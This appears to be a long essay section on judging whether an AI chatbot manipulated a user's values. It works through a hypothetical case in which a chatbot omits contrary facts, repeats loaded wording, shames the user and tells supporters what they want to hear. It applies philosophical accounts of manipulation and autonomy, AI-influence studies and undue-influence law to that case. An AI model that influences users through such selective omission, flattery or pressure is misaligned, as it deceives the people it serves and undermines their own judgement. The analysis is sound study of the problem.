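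Examples of manipulation are easier to agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists nagging, guilt trips, peer pressure, emotional blackmail, and gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on someone else's. But Mara's brother can't settle the matter by checking for these tactics. If the chatbot told her that local families were sleeping in their cars, it may have been making her feel guilty or telling her something she needed to know. He needs an account of what makes a tactic manipulative, and philosophers have proposed several.

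### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence. *(Online) Manipulation*, by the philosopher Michael Klenk, explains that on their view, manipulators influence people in a way that those people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of by trying. Shakespeare's Iago fits this view well. He plants false signs that Othello's wife is unfaithful, and the scheme works only while Othello doesn't see what Iago is doing.

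On this account, an assessor would have to find something about the influence that Mara didn't notice and couldn't easily have noticed. The chatbot's words were all on her screen, so the most likely candidates are why it used them and what it left out.

Klenk argues that some manipulation is done openly. In one example he borrows, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels her trip. In another, from the philosopher Moti Gorin, an employee openly tempts a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic to drink, so that the colleague will lose a promotion. Klenk adds the example of a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

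Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that these people were not manipulated. They can say that the daughter either couldn't resist the pressure, in which case her father came close to coercing her, or could resist it and acted on a poor reason. This keeps manipulation distinct from coercion, but the account also implies that a salesman who appeals to a car buyer's pride hasn't manipulated anyone if the buyer sees through it. Klenk objects that this makes manipulation depend on how alert or lucky the target is, and seems to blame victims for not noticing.

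We can answer part of that objection by distinguishing between trying to manipulate someone and succeeding, since the salesman tried but failed. Mara's brother needs the same distinction because her log may contain attempts at manipulation that didn't affect her.

### Bypassing reason

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Klenk also discusses, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This would explain what is wrong with calling the forest "scrub" until the word sounds natural, since repetition gives Mara no new reason to believe that the forest is scrub.

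Klenk thinks this account covers too much, since we often have good reason to act or feel without deliberating. Someone who shouts "look out!" isn't manipulating anybody. The account may also cover too little, because some manipulation depends on careful reasoning. Klenk retells a case from the Second World War in which Japanese propagandists promised to treat African American defectors well. The black soldiers knew this was a trick, but white soldiers couldn't be sure that the black soldiers knew, or that other white soldiers would trust them. The resulting distrust led the army to withdraw the African American units. Klenk uses the case against the hidden-influence account, but it is equally a problem for this one, because the scheme relied on soldiers reasoning about what other soldiers would think.

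To apply the account to Mara, an assessor would look for evidence that she weighed reasons or that something else moved her. If she argued with the chatbot for months and checked its figures, its influence probably wouldn't count as manipulation, even if it had chosen most of the reasons she weighed.

### Causing a mistake

The philosopher Robert Noggle argues in *Manipulation* that all ordinary manipulation works by introducing a mistake, though not necessarily a false belief. *Interpersonal Manipulation* summarises an earlier version of his theory, in which a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms for beliefs, desires or emotions. So even a completely open guilt trip can be manipulative if the guilt is out of proportion.

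The words "what the manipulator takes to be" matter in the New York example, where the father sincerely thinks his daughter ought to feel extremely guilty. By his own standards he isn't leading her into a mistake, so under the earlier version he would seem not to be manipulating her. An assessor could judge the guilt by the correct standard instead of his, but would then have to decide how guilty a daughter should feel about a holiday.

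Mara's brother would face the same problem. He could, without much controversy, point to her false belief that the forest is scrub. But if he said her mistake was caring too little about forests, he would be assuming what he wants to prove. An assessor who uses this account should name a mistake that supporters of the housing plan would also recognise.

### Indifference to showing reasons

Klenk's own account has two conditions. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method shows the person any reasons there may be for it. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk prefers to call this disregard "indifference". The earlier name, "carelessness", wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan in great detail.

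A manipulator in Klenk's sense may still care whether the person has good reasons. A parent who tricks a small child into going to bed may care a lot about the child's reasons for sleeping. The trick is still manipulation by Klenk's definition, because the parent chose it because it would work, not because it would show the child those reasons. Klenk suspects that such manipulation is often permissible, so even if Mara's chatbot manipulated her in this sense, her brother would need a further argument that it wronged her.

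He would need evidence of why the chatbot used one method instead of another. On Klenk's account, a manipulator would have used the same method even if that method had shown the person no reasons. If the chatbot gave Mara rent figures when they supported the plan and praised her compassion when they didn't, it would seem to have been using whichever method worked.

### Whether an AI has to intend anything

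Most of these accounts seem to require a manipulator with a mind. In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Werner (2024) describes Noggle's definition as involving an agent who intentionally influences someone's attitudes. In Klenk's account, the manipulator has an aim. If chatbots don't have intentions, they might seem unable to manipulate anyone.

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, avoids this conclusion by asking what happened to the person who was influenced. Klenk proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, whatever the source. Othello's beliefs would have the same fault if Iago were a robot. Even if Othello's wife really had been unfaithful, he could still complain about how Iago led him to believe it. But if he had got the idea from a bad dream, his belief would be tragic but not manipulated.

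For Mara, this means asking what the chatbot or its makers owed her, rather than what was in the chatbot's mind. She was presumably entitled to have the chatbot stop repeating a false description once she had given it contrary evidence. It is harder to say whether she was entitled to a balanced list of arguments every time she asked about housing.

Sometimes people intend the influence. If a property developer paid for instructions that told the chatbot to favour the plan, the developer used it as a tool, and the instructions would be the best evidence of that intention. In other cases, nobody may have intended the influence. Smith and colleagues point out that training a model on people's preferences can inadvertently reward it for agreeing with them.

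*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Micah Carroll and three co-authors, analyses manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. On one view, an assessor can treat a system's influence as intentional, without deciding whether the system has a mind, if training rewarded it for changing people in some way and it behaves as though it were pursuing that reward. A clear example comes from the simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, in which a recommender system trained for long-term engagement moved users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy.

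An incentive alone proves little, because a shopkeeper has an incentive to lie and may never do so. The assessor should check whether the behaviour follows the incentive. When Mara asked for the best case against the plan, the chatbot left out the owls. Her brother could ask the same question from several new accounts, mentioning the owls in each and posing as a supporter of the housing in some and an opponent in others. If the chatbot leaves out the owls only for supporters, it is probably telling people what they want to hear. If it leaves them out for everyone, it may be biased towards housing or bad at recalling what users have told it. If it rarely leaves them out, its answer to Mara was probably a slip, unless the company has updated the model since.

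### When every point is true

An influence can consist entirely of true and reasonable points. For illustration, suppose there are ten sound points about the housing plan, five on each side. Each point in favour multiplies the odds that the plan would do more good than harm by 1.5, and each point against divides them by 1.5. Someone who starts at 50–50 will still be there after hearing all ten. Someone who starts at 50–50, hears only the five in favour and mistakes them for a fair sample will end at odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1 (a probability of 88%), without making any other mistake.

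A barrister also presents only one side, but everyone in court knows it. Mara may have thought the chatbot was giving her a summary when it was making a case for the plan. If so, this would be manipulation on the hidden-influence account if she couldn't easily have discovered that the points were selected, and probably on Noggle's account, because she was wrong about what kind of list it was. It would be hard to argue that the list bypassed her reason. On Klenk's account, whether it was manipulation would depend on why the chatbot chose those points.

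In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) show how AI can influence people without their feeling any pressure. They asked 19 people to write about whether social media is good for society, using an AI assistant that favoured one side, and then interviewed them while replaying the session. The writers mostly accepted suggestions they agreed with, or at least didn't disagree with. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another denied being influenced, pointing out that they had rejected some of the suggestions.

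The writers could refuse the assistant's ideas but couldn't choose which ones it offered. It interrupted them with suggestions when they paused to think, and many began considering whether they agreed instead of working out what they thought. Even a rejected suggestion could change what they wrote, because some went on to argue against it.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the earlier experiment on the same question. The odds of a topic appearing in an essay were about four times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it, and 1.65 times as high counting only text that people typed themselves. Some of this association probably arose because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already written. The comparison between groups is better evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness,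 while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people without AI.

These assistants had a deliberate slant and put their suggestions directly into the text, so a chatbot may have a weaker effect. But even if Mara truthfully says that she accepted only points she agreed with, the chatbot could have determined which points she considered.

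### A pleasant ten-minute talk

Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks whether there is anything wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone we disagree with. Most people would say no, but they would also say that brainwashing people into obedience is wrong. Armstrong then asks what we should say if the two become the same thing because an AI can rewrite someone's goals in ten minutes of friendly talk.

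None of the accounts above was designed for this kind of case. The conversation might contain no lies, threats or guilt-tripping. Armstrong warns that people's approval of such conversations won't settle the question, because that approval may depend on the assumption that talk has limited power. Mara agreed to chat, but she may not have agreed to a conversation that could change her so much.

In a discussion of Stuart Armstrong (2017), *Hacking humans*, a reader asked whether power is what makes brainwashing wrong. Armstrong thought it was part of the reason. He also gave a more formal answer, that if an AI can use some kind of conversation to convince anyone of anything, the process is unlikely to track the truth. This helps to explain why nobody calls a clear mathematical proof brainwashing. Such a proof persuades nearly everyone who follows it, but a sound proof can't convince people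 equally well of the opposite.

Suppose a fair discussion would convince Mara that the plan is good in 60% of cases where it is good and 20% of cases where it isn't. Her being convinced would then triple the odds that it is good. If an all-powerful persuader could convince her 99% of the time either way, her being convinced would be no evidence at all. (These figures are also illustrative.)

This reasoning works best for beliefs. A value may not be true or false, but an assessor can still ask whether the outcome depended on Mara's own concerns and objections or only on what the AI was promoting. If the same chatbot could as easily have made her defend the forest more strongly, her new priorities reflect the chatbot more than they reflect her. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues tested moved moral verdicts in both directions, but only modestly, so it was far from able to convince anyone of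 anything.

### Exposing the tactic

If an influence works only while it is hidden, exposing it should weaken it. Smith and colleagues tested this with DISARM, their interface for exposing an AI's tactics during a conversation. Participants rated a statement's truth from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the AI. Of the participants, 238 saw a notice after the AI's third reply warning that the AI could be manipulative, and labels on the replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. The other 250 saw no disclosures.

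People moved an average of 15.3 points towards the AI's position without disclosure and 3.3 points with it. After adjusting for differences between topics, the gap was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

The 78% reduction may understate how well disclosure worked. Participants chose from topics on which their belief and confidence had been among their lowest, so regression to the mean would tend to raise their second ratings. For example, if regression added two points to both groups, the AI's own effect would be 13.3 points without disclosure and 1.3 with it, a reduction of 90%. Smith and colleagues had no group that talked with an honest AI, so the size of any regression is unknown.

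The lack of such a group also makes the result harder to interpret. The result shows that most of the influence depended on people not knowing what the AI was doing, but not that they saw through each tactic once they knew. People who learn that an adviser has a harmful hidden aim will sensibly discount its good arguments too. Labels might also have made an honest chatbot less persuasive.

In the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, by contrast, warning people about the assistant's bias didn't reduce its influence. General warnings may be weaker than labels on particular replies during a conversation. The kind of influence also differed, since people were putting the assistant's ideas into their own essays. Still, the result shows that knowing about a bias isn't always enough to resist it. Some of the influence may still have been hidden, because someone can know that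 an assistant is biased without knowing which suggestion affected them or what it never suggested.

The test can therefore miss manipulation that survives exposure, like the baby advertisements that worked on the marketing expert. It can also wrongly flag an honest argument that loses its influence because people no longer trust its source.

It is also harder to apply to someone whose values have already changed. Smith and colleagues exposed the tactics during the conversation, so they showed that disclosure can limit influence but did not show that it can reverse it. Their labels came from the AI's own plan for each reply. When two of the researchers tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, their agreement was only moderate, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. Anyone labelling Mara's log would also have to work from the text alone.

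Her brother could still try a two-step version of the test. First, someone neutral could tell Mara about the points the chatbot left out, without mentioning the chatbot. On another day, that person could show her where the chatbot had omitted them. If her view changes after the first step, it probably depended on her not knowing those points. If it changes only after the second, she may be reacting to the chatbot's conduct rather than the merits of the plan. If it doesn't change, she may have found other reasons for it during the eight months, or her values may have changed permanently.

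He shouldn't read much into the fact that she didn't accuse the chatbot at the time. Even with DISARM's labels on the screen, participants challenged the AI's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages and showed no resistance at all in about 40%. Her certainty isn't informative either, since participants' confidence in that study rose by about 11 points with or without disclosure.

### Where the accounts disagree about Mara

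The table applies the four accounts to Mara's log. The first three episodes come from the invented extract, and the fourth is an invented addition.

| Episode | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Causing a mistake | Indifference to showing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It offers to look up local rents | No | No | No | No, if it would have reported low rents too |
| It keeps saying "scrub" after she mentions owls | Doubtful, as she had reason to question it | Yes, if repetition persuaded her | Yes, if she came to believe it | Yes, if it used the word only for effect |
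| It leaves the owls out of the case against the plan | Yes, if she couldn't easily have noticed | No, as she weighed the four arguments it gave | Yes, if she thought the list was complete | Depends on why it left them out |
| It says she should be ashamed of opposing homes for families | No, as the pressure is open | Yes, if shame replaced thought | Yes, if the shame was excessive | Yes, if it chose shame because shame works |

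The offer to look up rents probably isn't manipulation on any of the four accounts, which is useful for Mara's brother to know if her concern for housing began there. The accounts differ most on the appeal to shame. An assessor who reported only that the chatbot "manipulated" Mara would leave out this difference. It would be better to say that the chatbot openly pressed her to feel more shame than she deserved, which counts as manipulation on Noggle's account but not if manipulation has to be hidden.

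The assessor should also say whether each episode contributed to the change. If Mara's letters show that she already put housing first in week 4, the chatbot's talk of "scrub" from week 5 can't have caused that change, however manipulative it was. Finding that none of the episodes was manipulative would not settle whether her new values are properly her own.

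## Deciding whether the new values are the person's own

Mara could tell her brother that she has thought hard about her new priorities and approves of them. This kind of approval, called endorsement, is the most natural test of whether someone's values are their own. Sharma and colleagues had their AI rater apply a version of it, counting a changed view as genuine moral learning if the user had reflected on it and felt that it represented their values. But Mara has to judge her new values by the values she has now, which may have come from the chatbot.

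In an online discussion about AI and changing values, one participant wrote that books and arguments had changed many of their views, and that they sometimes felt foolish about their old beliefs. Another asked them to imagine Karl, a vegan whom a hypnotist turns into a meat-eater. The new Karl would be glad of the change and think his old self an immoral fool. He would be just as glad if he had started as a meat-eater and the hypnotist had made him a vegan. His approval shows no more than that of Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories in the example by Carroll and colleagues. The vegan Karl can predict that he would be glad afterwards and still have no reason to visit the hypnotist.

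The first participant replied that nobody holds a value like veganism in isolation. Karl might learn facts that make veganism fit his other values better than eating meat does. He can therefore recognize a bad change by reflecting on it, as long as the hypnotist has left enough of Karl's other values unchanged to judge it by.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more an AI can shape people's preferences, the stronger the need for disclosure and ways to contest and reverse the influence, as well as for endorsement.

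### Judging by the present mind

On a structural account, values are a person's own if they fit with the rest of her present mind in the right way. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert 2009) explains the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's version using drug addicts who couldn't resist their cravings if they tried. A willing addict also wants the craving to move him, and for Frankfurt this higher-order desire makes his will his own. An unwilling addict has the same craving but wants to be rid of it, so it is alien to him.

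The philosopher Michael McKenna also classes Gerald Dworkin's account as non-historical. It emphasises a person's capacity to reflect on her desires and accept them or try to change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes other versions, in which a person's motives must fit her judgements about what is worth doing, her long-term plans, or what she cares about emotionally. On the strict versions, those attitudes can come from anywhere and needn't be rational or well informed.

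An assessor who accepted such an account would look for conflict within Mara. The assessor would consider the new priority fully hers if she is wholehearted about it, but not if she campaigns for the housing while wishing she could still care about the owls.

One objection is that a thorough alteration would make Mara wholehearted too. For Frankfurt, a person's higher-order desires determine which of her desires are her own, but someone could have implanted those as well, and appealing to a still higher desire raises the same problem. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) adds that a manipulator needn't remove the victim's ability to reflect. He could make the implanted values so central that she uses them to judge everything else and seldom questions them. If the chatbot has taught Mara that decent people put homes first, she will probably approve of the housing plan every time she reflects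 on it.

### Judging by history

Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* retells a case by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann spends 12 hours a day, seven days a week, on philosophy and enjoys almost every minute. Beth is equally talented but, after years of careful reflection, values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase any competing values. Beth then stays at the office into the evening to review a manuscript, which she would not have done before.

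Ann and Beth now match in every respect that matters on a structural account. If Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own and Beth's isn't, the difference must lie in how they acquired it. This is the main argument for historical accounts, on which values are a person's own only if she acquired them in the right way.

John Christman proposed a historical account of autonomy in 1991. As Weimer summarises it, a desire is autonomous if the person approved, or would have approved, of how it developed, and this approval didn't result from irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993) extends the idea to values and character traits. Beth's new values fail the test, since she almost certainly wouldn't have approved of brainwashing.

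In Christman's revised account, the test is whether the person would feel alienated from a value if she reflected on it in light of how she came to have it. Weimer thinks this brings back the old difficulty, because the person's reaction depends on her present mind. For example, Beth now loves her work, so she might thank the dean if she found out what he did.

Mele's 1995 account rules out fewer values as not the person's own. Beth's new values are not her own if they came about in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, such as the ability to assess and revise her values, and left her practically unable to shed them. Mele makes exceptions for people who arranged the bypassing themselves and those who already had values of their own that would support the new ones.

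These two accounts could disagree about Mara. She argued with the chatbot and checked its figures, so it engaged her capacities at least sometimes. The constant repetition of "scrub" may have bypassed them, but Mele's condition also requires that she can't now give up the resulting value. Her old concern for other people might also support the new priority. She would probably pass Mele's test, but she could fail Christman's original one if she would have objected to how the chatbot kept leaving out the owls.

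In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) explains why he requires only that people lack a bad history, not that they have a good one. He imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic with an adult's beliefs and values and the ability to shed any of them. If such a being is possible, she might be responsible for her first action, even though she has no history. Mara's brother should therefore look for something wrong in how Mara changed. He shouldn't expect her to prove that every step was sound, because few people could do that for any of their values.

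If history matters, examining Mara as she is now cannot settle whether her values are her own. Suppose a neighbour came to the same priorities through 20 years of work as a housing officer. A psychiatrist might interview both women, find them equally lucid, sincere and consistent, and still not know whether either had acquired her values acceptably. Their memories would differ, but people often misremember what they used to value. The psychiatrist would need evidence from when the values were forming, such as Mara's letters and the conversation log.

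### The structuralists' replies

Frankfurt replies by accepting the conclusion about Beth. Mele quotes him as saying that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way" as far as moral responsibility is concerned. Nobody chooses their upbringing, yet most of us still regard the values we got from it as ours.

David Shoemaker instead looks for a present difference between the two women. He suggests that implanted values aren't open to critical reflection and change, so someone who acts on them isn't acting on motives of her own. Weimer answers that a manipulator could leave her able to reflect on those values and change them.

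Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, argues that a person owns a desire or value if it belongs to, or partly rests on, a coherent set of psychological states. To clarify "coherent", Matheson imagines a narrator who can see everything in the person's mind and tries to tell an intelligible story about why she acted, using her memories and plans as well as her immediate motive.

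Suppose a hypnotist makes Larry want to rob a bank, though he has never been the type. The narrator of Larry's life can say only that he wanted to rob the bank and wanted to have that desire, so the desire isn't his. Harry, by contrast, robs banks regularly, and the hypnotist only reminds him of his usual reasons on a day when he would have stayed at home. Matheson holds Harry responsible for the robbery because it makes sense as part of his life.

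In another of Mele's cases, a kind woman called Beth wakes up with a serial killer's values and her old memories. Matheson argues that the narrator can't make sense of her, because nothing she remembers leads to the person she now is. If the manipulators replaced her memories too, her story would be coherent, but on a psychological view of personal identity she would be a different person from the original Beth. Matheson therefore thinks a structural account can handle both versions without considering her history.

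This reply works better for overnight brainwashing than for eight months of conversation. Mara remembers her friend's search for a flat, the figures on rents and the evenings she spent arguing, so the narrator would have plenty of material for a coherent story. A patient manipulator would supply such a story one small step at a time, while an honest but sudden change of heart might look less coherent.

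Talbert defends structuralism by arguing that we blame people for the ill will they show us, and that someone can show real malice whatever made her malicious. If Mara writes cruel letters to her old friends, they can reasonably resent her even if the chatbot made her cruel. But this settles only whether Mara is responsible for the letters, not whether the chatbot also wronged her or whether she has lost something that was hers.

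Cyr takes a middle position, in which a person's history can reduce their responsibility but can't remove it by itself. People have less control over what they do when it comes from a character they didn't help form. Beth is therefore responsible for reviewing the manuscript, but less so than Ann would be. Cyr adds that people gain control over their characters gradually, as children do, by reflecting on the values they happened to start with and then reshaping or endorsing them.

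If ownership of values works the same way, it could increase with time. Mara's new priority might be only weakly hers after eight months, but much more fully hers after three years of testing it against what she sees in housing offices and in the woods. She would have to do some of that testing away from the chatbot, or it could shape the reflection that was supposed to make the priority hers.

### Changes that no earlier standard can judge

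Christman's original test depends on what a person would have approved of, but people may be badly placed to judge new values before they hold them. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences are transformative: they change what people care about in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. Someone who has never wanted children may see parenthood as a loss, then become a parent and think it the best thing that ever happened to her, and it isn't obvious which judgement to trust.

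Cyr discusses Marcela Herdova, who goes further and argues that any major change in a person's values is a transformative experience, so nobody can rationally choose it for the reasons that might justify it. She concludes that if manipulation reduces responsibility, such changes should too. Cyr accepts the comparison and applies it to a despicable man whose religious conversion leaves him with new values. In Cyr's view, the man deserves some credit for his first good deed, but less than someone who had worked to become good. A historicist who treated the conversion like brainwashing would have to give him no credit.

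People can also take part in changing their own values. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes how someone can work towards a value that she only partly grasps. She might take a music course, for instance, because she suspects there is more to the music than she can yet hear. If Mara told a friend in the first week that she had neglected people's need for homes and wanted to understand it better, her change may have begun as aspiration. The chatbot would then have been helping with her own project, although it could still have taken the project over.

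Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that people whose values change should choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Suppose, for illustration, that Mara used to rate saving the forest 3 points above the housing and now rates the housing 2 points above the forest. If her past self gets a weight of *w* and her present self gets the rest, she should save the forest when

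3*w* > 2(1 − *w*)

or when *w* is more than 0.4. This could help her decide how to vote, but it doesn't show whether her new values are her own. If the chatbot subverted them, her present self should presumably get less weight, so she would have to settle the question of ownership before she could choose *w*.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster examines adaptive preferences, which people form when they stop wanting what they can't have. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Mara might likewise have stopped caring about the forest because the council seemed certain to clear it, and the chatbot might have helped her feel at peace with that. Elster contrasts this unconscious process with deliberately shaping one's own desires. If the council drops the plan, Mara's brother could see whether her old love of the forest comes straight back, which would suggest she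 had probably adapted to losing it, or whether she keeps pressing for homes there, which would make adaptation a poor explanation.

### How far the person directed the change

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann proposes judging a change of values by how far the person determined the process themselves. In one example, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening closely and comes to love jazz. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but only after joining a cult that venerates it and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members appreciate it.

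Daniel and Elsa both end up valuing jazz, so the merits of jazz can't explain why only Elsa's change seems wrong. Ammann's explanation is that Daniel chose the process that changed him and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it whenever he liked, whereas the cult severely weakened Elsa's ability to do the same.

A third person, Finley, watches videos about jazz because a recommender system keeps suggesting them, and becomes obsessed. Ammann finds this case ambiguous. Finley had no earlier sense that jazz might be worthwhile, and the system served its owner's commercial interests and may have encouraged compulsive viewing. But nobody coerced Finley as the cult coerced Elsa. Mara's case falls somewhere between Daniel's and Finley's, since she asked her own questions but didn't choose which considerations came up.

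One reader of Ammann's proposal pointed out that antidepressants can change what people value by acting directly on the brain, and that we seldom object if patients take them voluntarily. But a patient might do so without knowing that the drug could have a disastrous effect. The same reader imagined people being offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes them slightly more murderous. Each pill makes the next more acceptable, so a person could become evil through a series of free choices. Another reader objected that some good changes may be impossible to interrupt safely, just as it can be dangerous to stop halfway across a hanging bridge.

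Ammann acknowledges that the criterion would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. She accepts this because she thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse. She also calls the proposal a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education, which are difficult cases because small children can't direct or leave their own upbringing.

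Ammann also explains why preventing a legitimate change in values can be harmful. A society that stopped people from exploring new values would take away some of their freedom to shape their own lives, even if they were still content with their old values. AI could have this effect without forbidding anything. She describes George, whose AI assistant suggests hobbies and communities that suit the values he already has. The better it does this, the less likely he is to come across something he would learn to care about.

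If Mara's chatbot had done the same, she would still rank the forest first, and her brother would have noticed nothing wrong. If he now tries to restore her old values, he should hold himself to the standard he applies to the chatbot. Nagging her until she gives in would be no more legitimate just because it restored those values.

### Questions an assessor can answer

An assessor can collect evidence relevant to both structural and historical accounts, even though they can't settle the dispute between the two. The table lists four questions to ask about Mara, with example answers that would help show whether her new values are her own.

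| Question | Suggests they are her own | Suggests they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Would the earlier Mara have accepted this process? | She used to seek out opponents and argue with them | She once quit a campaign because its leaflets hid awkward facts |
| Could she have left it? | She took breaks and used other sources | When she tried to stop, the chatbot made her feel guilty |
| Can she still revise the result? | She takes new evidence about the forest seriously | She dismisses all of it unread |
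| Can she state the case for her old view? | A conservationist would recognise it as fair | She can offer only a caricature |

The first question must be whether the earlier Mara would have accepted how her view changed, not whether she would have accepted the view itself. She would have been dismayed by her present view however she had reached it, just as vegan Karl would be dismayed to learn that he would one day eat meat. The best evidence of what she would have accepted is what she did or wrote before she used the chatbot. However, her earlier standards could have been poor. Someone brought up to distrust all outsiders would have rejected even a fair discussion with one.

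To be free to leave, Mara needed not only a way to close the app but also some idea that the chatbot was influencing her, and somewhere else to take her questions. If she had fallen out with her friends and talked to nobody else about the plan, she was less free to leave than her breaks from the chatbot might suggest.

Weimer's work is most useful for the third question. He borrows Mele's case of Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately becomes addicted to heroin to study the addiction. She later decides the experiment is too dangerous, but can't stop. She developed her desire for heroin autonomously but no longer possesses it autonomously. Weimer adds a second addict, who could stop if she decided to, but whose craving prevents her from ever thinking clearly about whether she should. He concludes that to keep a value autonomously, a person must be able to recognise when new evidence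 calls for reviewing it, review it rationally, and act on the result.

A value can be Mara's own even if she can't drop it at will. Martin Luther reportedly told his accusers that he could do no other, but that doesn't mean his convictions weren't his own. Weimer would begin to doubt that they were his own if Luther had been unable to take in reliable evidence that someone had forged the Bible passages he relied on. Mara can be just as firm about housing, but her brother should worry if she can't consider a survey that finds owls, or if she can't stop campaigning for the plan after concluding that it's a mistake.

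The last question helps show whether Mara rejected her old values or simply lost them, as Beth did when the brainwashers erased hers. Mara could write a page defending the forest without the chatbot's help, and someone from the conservation group who doesn't know who wrote it could judge whether it represents their view fairly. A poor page wouldn't prove much by itself, since many people are bad at defending views they gave up for good reasons. A good page wouldn't prove that the process that changed her values was fair.

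The answers may conflict. Suppose Mara can revise her new view and defend the old one well, but the earlier Mara would have been outraged by how the chatbot treated her. Her values are her own on Frankfurt's account if she is wholehearted about them, but not on Christman's original account. Cyr's approach suggests that they are hers to a lesser degree and may become more so. An assessor should report which account each answer depends on, because simply calling her values "subverted" would hide a philosophical choice that Mara might reasonably dispute.

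In some cases the accounts agree. Suppose the company had said openly that its chatbot favoured building homes, and Mara used it to hear the best arguments for a view she didn't share. She argued back, spent a month away from it and talked to people on both sides. She now ranks housing above the forest, as the chatbot does. But she can still make a good case for the owls, and she dropped her support for one part of the site after reading an ecologist's report. The chatbot changed her values and she is now aligned with it, but it hasn't subverted them. Her brother may still think she is wrong about the forest, and he can try to persuade her.

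## How courts and regulators judge influence over a person's will

Courts judge influence even though philosophers disagree about what makes values a person's own. They can cancel a will, gift or contract if someone obtained it by undue influence, which means overpowering the other person's judgement. This is easier than judging a change of values because the court usually has only one transaction to examine.

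The test for wills is strict. In *Rice v. Clark* (2002), as quoted in Max Wachtel's *50 State Undue Influence Project*, the California Supreme Court required pressure directly on the making of the will, strong enough to destroy the person's free agency. Suppose Mara left her house to a housing charity after months of conversation with a chatbot changed what she cares about. That change might completely explain the bequest, but a court applying this test would probably not find undue influence unless the chatbot had also pressed her about the will.

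The person who challenges a will normally has to prove undue influence. In California, the burden of proof shifts to the suspected influencer if they had a relationship of trust with the person who made the will, helped to get it made, and gained unduly from it. A carer who takes a patient to a lawyer and then inherits the patient's house may therefore have to prove that the patient chose freely. Trust makes people easier to influence, and the carer knows far more than the challenger about what happened in private. In 1872, California's Civil Code already covered people who misuse another person's confidence or their own authority, in a section that Nerenberg (2021) quotes in *Undoing Undue Influence*.

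Courts can't rely on the victim's testimony. By the time anyone contests a will, its maker is usually dead, and a living victim may sincerely deny the influence. Other direct evidence is scarce because undue influence happens without witnesses (California Courts, 2024). Judges therefore look at the circumstances, such as who arranged the transaction and whether the person had independent advice, and at how far the outcome departs from the person's earlier intentions.

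### Four factors applied to Mara

California law defines undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will, causes them to act or refrain from acting, and "results in inequity" (FindLaw, *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, 2025). A judge must consider four factors, but Quinn and Heisler explain in *Undue Influence* (2019) that a judge can find undue influence without all four.

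The definition requires an act or a failure to act, so a change in Mara's priorities alone wouldn't meet it. Suppose she also gave the housing campaign £20,000, most of her savings. The details in the last column are also invented, except those already in her story.

| Factor | Evidence a judge could consider | Mara and the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Illness, distress, isolation or dependency, and whether the influencer knew or should have known | She had told it she was lonely |
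| Apparent authority | Standing as a relative, carer, adviser or expert | She treated it as an expert on planning |
| Tactics | Control of information or contacts, affection, intimidation, haste, secrecy | It praised her and left out the owls, but never hurried her or asked for secrecy |
| Fairness of the result | Cost to the person, and departure from earlier intentions or conduct | She lost most of her savings, after ten years of giving to conservation |

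Under the statute, a departure from earlier conduct counts as evidence of an unfair result, but an unfair result isn't sufficient proof by itself. This protects people who really have changed their minds. Without this limit, Mara's brother could win just by producing her old donation receipts.

This case differs from an ordinary one mainly because the chatbot gained nothing from Mara's gift. A human influencer's gain supplies a motive, helps the court decide whom to suspect, and can help shift the burden of proof. The campaign that received the gift may never have known about the conversations. The company that runs the chatbot earns money from Mara's subscription, but would have earned the same if she had gone on defending the forest. Her brother would therefore probably have to prove the influence himself. His position would be stronger if a property developer had paid to slant the chatbot's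 answers, because then a person would have stood to gain.

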